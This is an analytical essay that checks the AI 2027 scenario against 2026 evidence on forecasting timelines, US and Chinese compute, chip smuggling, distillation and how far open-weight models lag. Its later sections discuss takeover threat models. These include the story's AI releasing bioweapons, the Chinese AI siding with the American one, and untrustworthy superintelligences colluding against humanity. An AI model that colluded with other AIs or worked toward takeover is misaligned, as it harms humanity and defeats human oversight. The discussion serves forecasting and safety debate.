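The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier several times during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. At that pace, the story's takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further. They later raised the 65% figure to 75%.

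In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress in coding had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's was still January 2030.

In the August update, Lifland and colleagues also changed the model in a way that favours the critics. They included the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

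METR's report then changed their forecasts more than anything else that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of reaching that speed by November below 4%. All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

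The claim that Anthropic is five months ahead of schedule depends on how one compares the two speeds. A simple conversion, which assumes that algorithms supply half of normal progress, turns 1.7 into a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain passes that figure in autumn 2026, which would put Anthropic roughly on schedule. The simple conversion ignores diminishing returns, which may explain the difference.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, on either side of the story's date of August. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, but it had assigned such a high speed a very low probability, so this result comes from a small and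 unusual set of simulations. The team published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

These updates are mainly about when AI will be able to do all the research. They are much weaker evidence about whether the multiplier will then be 5 or 25. METR's report had been public for three weeks when Patel released the debate, and Erdil still gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029.

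## The dispute over China's computing power

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China 10%. The AI Futures Project says this two-to-one disadvantage is the main reason DeepCent works at half of OpenBrain's pace. Many readers thought the scenario underrated China, which designs its own AI chips and has plenty of electricity. As of 2026, China has about as many chips as the scenario predicted, but the leading American companies are growing so quickly that two to one may instead understate DeepCent's disadvantage.

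### The forecast of world supply

In the compute supplement, Dean counted every chip at least a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's H100 and converted it to H100-equivalents by its peak processing speed. The world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. Dean projected 100 million by December 2027, a growth rate of about 2.25 times a year.

That rate combines two trends. Each year, chips get about 1.35 times as fast per square millimetre, and factories produce about 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean based the second number on the two main bottlenecks in the supply chain, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips need HBM, which is made of stacked memory chips, because it can supply data to a processor very quickly, and advanced packaging joins the two together. Basic silicon manufacturing was not a bottleneck, because AI chips took up at most 3% of the Taiwanese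 firm TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Dean thought output of both packaging and HBM could double each year, then lowered the rate to 1.65 because newer designs are harder to make.

Supply has since grown faster than Dean projected. The projection was 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running. For 2026, Dean expected 25 million new H100-equivalents from all manufacturers, while Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia alone.

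### How the forecast divides the chips

Dean estimated separately who owns the chips and who uses them, since OpenAI, for example, rents most of its compute from companies such as Microsoft. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent owned about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. To estimate China's total use, Dean added half of the compute outside China and the United States, which brought the share to about 14%. Much of that outside compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably use the chips or smuggle them home.

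Dean expected China to have about 13% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 and to devote 90% of it to AGI, which gives the national project 12% of the world total. The forecast puts the share of China's compute devoted to AGI in 2024 at 20% in one place and 40% in another. The 2027 figure doesn't depend on either number, but it depends on a political guess that Beijing will merge nearly all of the country's AI compute into one effort.

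The leading American company's share of the world's compute roughly quadruples over the same three years. The world total also grows about tenfold, so the company ends up with about 40 times as much compute as it started with.

Dean's supplement doesn't show where China's 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 come from. The split between Huawei, smuggling and legal imports appears only in a note to the story.

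### Why chips matter when researchers are plentiful

AIs that do research need chips to run on and to test their ideas. In Dean's projection for late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run these AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, up from 1% and 4% in 2024. Dean kept the share for running them at 6% because extra AI researchers would take chips away from the experiments. A project with half the compute has to run half as many experiments, or smaller ones.

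The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post on the compute gap, uses the same reasoning to answer people who expect Chinese talent to make up for a shortage of chips. It supposes China might eventually have two to four times as much research talent as the United States. In the takeoff forecast, a thousand times as much talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times. The post therefore concludes that China's advantage in people would make very little difference.

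That conclusion is too strong for the period when people still do the research. If every doubling of talent helps by the same percentage, a 25-fold gain from a thousand times the talent implies about a 1.9-fold gain from four times the talent. That is enough to offset a good part of a compute shortage. The argument works better for late 2027, when AIs do the research in both countries and the number of talented people hardly matters.

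### The case that the forecast underrates China

Dean's model of chip production focuses on TSMC and the Korean and American companies that make HBM. China's factories appear only briefly, in the part about who will own the chips. Critics said a forecast about a race with China should have modelled what China can make.

They had a good example a week after the scenario came out, when Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384. It links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips so closely that they work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips. Large linked systems are particularly useful for the scenario's AI, because a big reasoning model runs quickly only if it is split across many chips that can pass data among themselves. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200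 at about 2.5. At those rates, Huawei's system has about 290 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's about 180. Epoch AI considers linked systems arguably Huawei's most competitive area.

The critics also argue that electricity and construction could favor China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast Chinese expansion of power generation that could help narrow the gap in AI. If American datacenters run short of power while Chinese ones have a surplus, China can make do with less efficient chips by running more of them.

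### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project bases its answer mostly on spending. At publication, it estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and that export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. On those figures, China adds about 16% as much compute each year as the United States does. It already had about a fifth as much total compute, so it would fall slightly further behind.

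Linking chips together makes better use of them but doesn't change this sum, because Huawei still has to make or buy the chips. To match Nvidia's best system, Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about twice as much silicon and memory. Those parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, and the AI Futures Project expected costs to rise further if Huawei had to rely on Chinese suppliers.

The post argues that the United States can find enough electricity for 2027 and 2028. Dean expected all American AI datacenters to need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. The post concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, by which time China might make good chips in large numbers.

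They also argue that their assumptions about export controls and the pooling of chips already favour China.

### How many chips Huawei makes

The scenario's forecast of the number of Chinese chips has been fairly accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s. If production was steady within each year, Huawei added up to about 740,000 H100-equivalents between mid-2025 and mid-2026, compared with 800,000 in the scenario.

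But many of those chips used foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate assumes it will use up the rest in 2026. Half of this year's chips are a new model, the 950PR, which avoids the memory shortage by using slower memory that China can make in bulk. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

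Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, in line with Dean's estimate of about three years. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the version of the 950 with faster memory, but the two may move equal amounts of data per dollar. How fast a chip moves data often limits how fast a model can answer users, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for answering users than for training.

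DeepSeek's plans fit this pattern. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia to serve its users and has no current plans to train models on them. Together they would equal about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A total in H100-equivalents therefore overstates how much research China can do with its chips.

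### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

Huawei supplies only part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is close to the 2.25 million that AI 2027 implies for that date, midway between 1.5 million in mid-2025 and 3 million in mid-2026.

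The smuggling estimate is the least certain part. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Dean's figures for power use, that would be between 1.2 and 2 million H100-equivalents. This is well above Epoch AI's median, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

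Erich Grunewald's median forecast was that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100s to one B300, that is 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The mix he expected is very different from the one in AI 2027.

| Source of new chips | AI 2027, year to mid-2026 | Grunewald's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic Huawei chips | 53% | About 25% |
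| Legal imports | 17% | About 60% |
| Smuggling | 30% | About 15%, including Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries |

Grunewald's median estimate of China's total for 2026 is 800,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei accounts for 25% of that, or 200,000, because Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei's production. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is more than four times as high, partly because it includes the 950PR, a chip that doesn't need HBM. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei raises China's total to about 1.5 million, which happens to be the amount China adds in a year in AI 2027.

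These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald noted that one cluster in Southeast Asia, which ByteDance rents from the American company Oracle, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents (about 625,000 H100-equivalents) by the summer. Dean's estimate of China's share includes some compute of this kind, so checking it against the number of chips inside China requires adding the rented ones.

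### Export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but loopholes and smuggling have weakened the rules. The AI Futures Project assumed that both would continue until August 2027, when the White House in the story tightens the rules.

In reality the tightening started earlier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented outside China and the use of American models' outputs for training. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that the Commerce Department had issued a new rule and that more legislation was coming. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that these pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

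Nobody yet knows how well the United States will enforce the new measures. If they work, they will reduce the two sources of computing power that Huawei would find hardest to replace, imported Nvidia chips and rented ones. The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents dates from October, before the crackdown.

### What one datacenter shows

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much electricity the buildings could use from the number and size of the cooling units, then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the three working buildings hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacenter in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

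That ratio compares two sites and doesn't measure the gap between the countries. Horinger has only about 3% of the compute in China, which shows how scattered that compute is. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4% of the national total. In *AI 2027*, the Centralized Development Zone has 40% of China's compute by February 2027. Cottier and Bye found no site close to that share in a broad search of China's main datacenter regions.

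Horinger also weakens the argument from cheap electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its power use at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, or about 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Dean forecast 0.7 kilowatts and $20,000 per H100-equivalent for the average new datacenter in 2026. This suggests that China needs about three times as much electricity for the same compute and pays about four times as much, though the comparison is rough because Dean's figures are projections.

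Construction has not been especially quick either. Workers started clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI expects a building that was already under construction in August 2026 to open in early 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

The spending gap between the two countries may be larger than the AI Futures Project assumed. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* counts more than $865 billion of AI infrastructure spending by American technology companies since 2022 and about $67 billion by Chinese ones, a ratio of 13 to one. It warns that the Chinese figure may be too low because state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms also build datacenters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven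 to one. China could hardly have bought that much with a thirteenth of the money while paying more for each chip, so the Chinese spending figure probably is too low.

### Whether two to one is right

The two-to-one ratio compares one American company with all of China, so it depends on how much compute a single American lab has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the compute then in operation. Anthropic had 1 million or more, and xAI had between 600,000 and 700,000. Google owned far more than any of them but rented much of it out, so its AI lab may not have had more than OpenAI. The five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world total.

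OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The table compares these figures with the story's. Its range for China at the end of 2026 adds 800,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents to the 2 million China had a year earlier, and leaves out rented chips.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | August 2027 in the story |
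|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million sold | At least 43 million | 80 million |
| Leading American lab | 1.7 million | About 7 million | 16 million |
| China | About 2 million | 2.8 to 3.5 million | 8 million |

At the end of 2025, China had slightly more compute than OpenAI, so a Chinese project that pooled all of it could have matched OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI has two to two and a half times as much compute as China. Adding a million rented chips to China's total lowers the ratio to between 1.5 and 1.8.

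AI 2027's forecast for the American side in August 2027 looks about right. If OpenAI keeps growing at its recent rate, or slows only a little, it will have 15 to 17 million H100-equivalents by then. The forecast of 8 million for China looks too high. At its 2026 pace, China would have between 3.3 and 4.5 million, and OpenAI would have three to five times as much computing power. China could narrow that ratio to between two and three to one by using all 2.8 million of the rented chips forecast for the end of 2027, but those are among the chips that the US government is now trying to cut off. More smuggling than Epoch AI's median estimate would also narrow the ratio.

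All of these ratios are based on China pooling all its computing power, which it has not done so far. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers, so there is no comparable estimate for a Chinese lab. But the gap in computing power between OpenAI and any single Chinese company must be wider than the gap between OpenAI and China as a whole.

A wider compute gap would fit DeepCent's reported pace better than the scenario's ratio does. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about how compute affects research speed, a lab with half of OpenBrain's compute works at about three-quarters of its speed, and a lab with a fifth works at 53%. For DeepCent to move at half of OpenBrain's pace, as the scenario claims, OpenBrain would therefore need nearly six times as much compute, slightly above the range that current trends suggest for 2027.

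## The view that followers keep up

A shortage of chips slows a company's own research, but a follower can skip some of that research by copying the leader. Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, the best Chinese models stayed within about ten months of the best American ones, and usually much closer, even though China had far less compute. If that pattern holds, DeepCent will get OpenBrain's discoveries soon after they are made, however fast OpenBrain's AIs work.

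DeepCent's lag stays constant if it makes the same progress as quickly as OpenBrain did earlier. In autumn 2027, a shortage of chips limits DeepCent to about two-thirds of that speed, so copying has to save it a third of the work. If OpenBrain had five times DeepCent's compute, DeepCent would work at 53% of OpenBrain's speed and would have to save nearly half. If copying saved more than the required share, the lag would shrink. At two-thirds speed, with half the work saved, DeepCent would progress a third faster than OpenBrain had and reduce its lag by about ten days every month.

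### How a follower borrows speed

The easiest thing for a follower to copy is the knowledge that something works. When OpenAI released o1, other companies learned that training a model to reason at length worked, and they could skip many of the alternatives. If one idea in five works and each takes the same amount of work to test, a follower that knows which one to try does a fifth of the work of testing them all. Most of the saving is in experiments, the part of research that a shortage of chips limits most.

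Published work saves followers more effort, because a paper describes the method and an open-weight model contains the finished result. American and Chinese developers copy from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The leader probably gains less, since it already knows much of what a follower publishes.

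Hiring brings in knowledge that companies don't publish, including which experiments failed. But a recruit's knowledge starts to go out of date on the day they leave. If the old employer has a multiplier of 25, a recruit who spends a month between jobs misses about two years' worth of research at the normal pace. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's human staff can barely follow what their AIs are doing, so they would have less to tell a new employer.

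A follower can also use the leader's products in its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier depends on which AI a lab has, so a follower that rents the leader's public model, which runs on the leader's chips, gets roughly the multiplier the leader had when that model was its best. If a leader sold each model three months after first using it, its rivals would have AI researchers only a little more than three months behind its own, even if they couldn't train such models themselves. But they would be sending their research plans through a competitor's servers.

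### Distillation and the American accusation

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

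In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to companies short of compute because they can reuse one expensive answer many times.

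Distillation can help a follower close a gap but not take the lead. It can't reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model still needs chips for training. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that their advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. American officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is legal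 and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

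American companies' countermeasures against distillation provide a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary (佘, 2026), describes a lull of more than two months after the companies strengthened their defences. From late July, Chinese developers released only fast, cheap models, and critics concluded that they had depended on distillation all along. In October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which brought open-weight models within 3 points of the best closed model on one widely used index, compared with 12 before. 佘 considers this the clearest counterexample to the critics, and notes that Moonshot credits the success of its previous model, K3, to its own architecture.

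K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than that suggests, because Moonshot built it on K3. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models differ mainly in the last stage of training, for which Moonshot reports using much more compute. K3.1 Pro would have kept anything K3 had learned from American models before the new defences. A Chinese model trained from scratch since the summer would be a better test.

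### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The gap between them is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and American companies make the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag by counting the days back from the public release of its weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, designed for comparing models over time.

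By this method, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and none had by 3 December, when K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A lag measured at release is therefore a low point. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which suggests that access to American chips doesn't by itself keep a follower close.

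Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. On its own capability index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis index and finds that the lag peaked at almost 10 months with DeepSeek V3, then fell to 2 to 3.5 months.

| Models | Yardstick | Lag in months |
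|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 4.3 |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 |
| Kimi K3, summer 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Best open-weight models, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 |
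| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within about a month of each other, so the large drop between them partly reflects the different indexes. R1 was also DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, and it caught up with a kind of model that OpenAI had only recently introduced.

The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of date. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate. Tests also go out of date as models master them, so SemiAnalysis divides the history into eras and judges early models by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

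The cybersecurity figure comes from an October 2026 report by Epoch AI, published about a week before K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro may not have narrowed that gap much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). A cybersecurity test of the public model would therefore understate what Moonshot can do in-house.

### Adding the models nobody has released

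AI 2027 measures DeepCent's lag from OpenBrain's best models, including those it keeps to itself. Raschka's method can't do that, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The two kinds of lag are related by

true lag = lag between releases + leader's release delay − follower's release delay.

Suppose an American company uses a model for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese company waits one month. If the Chinese model is released three months after the American one, the Chinese company is actually six months behind. If both companies wait equally long, the gap between releases equals the true lag.

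The AI Futures Project notes that a company often takes a few months to release a model after getting its first internal results, partly because it needs time for safety testing. Followers probably release sooner, since a model that only matches the best model of a few months ago quickly loses its appeal. But followers also take some time to release a model. Willison (2026) reported at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot was selling access to the model on 23 October. If that date is used, the model was 52 days behind rather than 64.

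Estimates of how far DeepSeek-R1 lagged behind OpenAI depend heavily on the date used for OpenAI's model. AI 2027 counts from the release of the full version of o1, a month before R1. Raschka counts 130 days, from OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI must have had the model in-house for some time before that, so the true lag was more than four months unless DeepSeek had also delayed releasing R1.

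The six-month lead that the scenario gives for mid-2026 looks about right, or slightly too long. Kimi K3 was about three months behind American models when it was released that summer, and the lead would have been six months if American companies held their models back before release for about three months longer than Moonshot did. The private benchmarks suggest a larger gap. By autumn, K3.1 Pro had cut the lag between releases to about two months.

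Open models have stayed only a few months behind closed ones, but each month now brings more progress. In Raschka's figures, closed models reached 323 points in early June 2026, 337 at the start of September and 368 by 3 December. A lag of about three months therefore meant a gap of 14 points in September and 31 in December. Three readings can't establish a trend, and a point may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the index. Still, AI 2027 predicts this combination of a steady lag and a widening capability gap. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes the same pattern in the market, where closed models keep mastering more valuable tasks and open ones keep catching up.

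### Which channels OpenBrain can close

AI 2027 accepts that copying works, since DeepCent makes its biggest gain by stealing Agent-2. But it argues that OpenBrain will close most of the channels for copying just as research accelerates.

From January 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house. Apart from the spies, only about 200 of its researchers and 50 officials know everything Agent-2 can do. Outsiders can't rent or distil the model, and they may not know its new abilities are possible. OpenBrain has little commercial reason to release Agent-2, because further training is still improving it.

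In May the government requires security clearances for everyone working on the models. To stop leaks, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and supporters of AI safety. Losing these staff would have seriously set back its work in 2025, but AIs now do so much of the work that the loss has little effect. By August, when wiretaps lead to the capture of the last spy, OpenBrain's multiplier has risen to 25, from 3 in January.

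Acceleration also makes the remaining channels less useful. In August, DeepCent's two-month lag equals 2.7 research-years. By November, when OpenBrain's multiplier is about 250, DeepCent would have to be only four days behind to keep the gap that small, so secrets would have to spread about fifteen times faster. Copying might hold the lag at two months, but hiring, papers and distillation all take longer than four days. Only the theft of new weights, or direct access to OpenBrain's current model, could plausibly keep DeepCent that close.

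Even so, AI 2027 leaves DeepCent some ways to learn from OpenBrain. The last spy's reports include the plans for Agent-4, which OpenBrain doesn't have until September. DeepCent is two months behind in August, so those plans cover roughly its next three months of development. The spying therefore helps DeepCent well into autumn, when its lag grows in the scenario. DeepCent still has to train the models itself, with fewer chips, but it knows which designs will work. If that saves a third of the work, the lag should stay at two months in November rather than grow to three.

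In July, OpenBrain again gives DeepCent a way to benefit from its work by releasing Agent-3-mini. The model is a distilled version of Agent-3 and better than OpenBrain's typical employee, so DeepCent could use it for research or train on its answers. AI 2027 doesn't specify how much better it is than DeepCent's improved copy of Agent-2, so its value to DeepCent is unclear. In October, a whistleblower's memo reaches *The New York Times*, and the world learns what Agent-4 can do.

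DeepCent would gain little from spying on OpenBrain's American rivals, whose security is probably weaker, because it is already ahead of them.

Whether a real leader would close so many channels depends on competition. In September and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released major models within weeks of one another. A company that withheld its best model would have lost customers and the revenue it needs for chips. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can withhold its best model in early 2027 because its rivals are months behind. Frequent releases give followers recent models to copy, though companies may still be holding back better ones.

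Some of the leader's advantages are hard to copy even from a public model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed companies will pull ahead by training their models continuously on feedback from users. A follower can distil such a model's answers, but it can't run the same training process without a comparable number of users.

### Whether defenders need the best AI

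Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a large capability gap need not produce an equally large gap in power. He mainly criticises the race ending, in which a single AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. There, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks an AI somewhat behind the best could use the same technology to build adequate defences.

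Buterin imagines that better air filtering cuts disease transmission to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people cut it to a third of that, and stronger immune systems reduce it by another third. Together these cut transmission 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 others, they now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak dies out. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters and sensors. The defences needn't be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

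Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, since developers can use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it. If only the attacker has a superhuman AI for finding flaws, the attacker wins for a while. Buterin proposes that people guard against persuasion by checking what they are told with a loyal AI of their own, slightly weaker than the one trying to manipulate them.

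A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows a problem with the cybersecurity argument. An open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, so a better AI for finding flaws wouldn't have protected users who were still waiting for the fixes.

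If Buterin's argument also holds for countries, China could be far behind in AI and still be safe from conquest. Officials in AI 2027, however, worry that a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". In the story, sabotage campaigns against a well-defended DeepCent slow it by up to 40% but don't stop it, though OpenBrain's lead at that point is small.

Buterin's argument still depends on the size of the gap, because he accepts that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets so far ahead that nobody else even roughly keeps up. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a larger one. In AI 2027, growth is faster than exponential. Buterin therefore wants technology to spread widely, and thinks that American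 companies' determination to beat China makes the world less safe.

Commenting on the article in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a friendly AI could defeat any particular attack with enough preparation. But Kokotajlo thought that if AI took off as fast as it does in the story, a defender six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defender hadn't considered or sabotage the defender's preparations. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need an AI that people could trust, and Kokotajlo expected the extra work of making one to take more than three months.

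Tom Davidson was less worried about a six-month delay. Building the factories and machines needed for a takeover would take years, as would building defences, so an AI six months behind would still have time to respond. If Davidson is right, even a very large gap in software might not be decisive. For Kokotajlo to be right, the stronger AI would have to win by outwitting or undermining its opponents before physical construction matters much.

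By Kokotajlo's standard of three months, DeepCent is close enough to be a useful defender for most of 2027. But it is useless in both endings because its AI sides with the American AI instead of protecting people from it. Lukas Finnveden argued more generally in the same discussion that several untrustworthy superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter replied that one of them might do better by siding with humans in return for, say, 80% of the resources. A third pointed out that humans would have no way to enforce this bargain once the AI no longer needed them.

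## The dispute over one American leader and one Chinese project

AI 2027 has one serious AI project in each country. OpenBrain pulls ahead of its American rivals during 2027, while China merges its AI companies into a group led by DeepCent. OpenBrain's dominance widens the American lead, because a company without close rivals can keep its best models to itself, which makes them harder to copy. The merger narrows the lead by giving the Chinese project far more chips than any Chinese company would have alone.

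### What each choice does to the lead

In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases a model when its rivals are catching up. It does this with Agent-1 in early 2026, the cheaper Agent-1-mini later that year, and Agent-3-mini in July 2027. In the first half of 2027, no rival is close enough to take its customers, so OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, and DeepCent can get it only by stealing it.

OpenBrain could hardly have waited so long to release its models if a rival had been one month behind. DeepCent could then have used more recent public models in its own research, or trained on their answers.

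China's merger helps DeepCent. The AI Futures Project estimated that China had about 15% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 but that DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the story, the merged project uses 10%, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American company. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about compute and research speed implies that a project with half of OpenBrain's compute works at about three-quarters of its speed, but a company with a twentieth at only about 30%. If DeepCent had been that small, its two-month lag in August 2027 would have grown to about four months by November, instead of three.

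AI 2027 calls its treatment of centralization conservative, because China pools nearly all its compute by 2027 while the United States barely pools any. That is fair for chips. But having a single American leader helps OpenBrain, because the company can then keep its work secret without losing too much.

### Whether the other American companies would stay close

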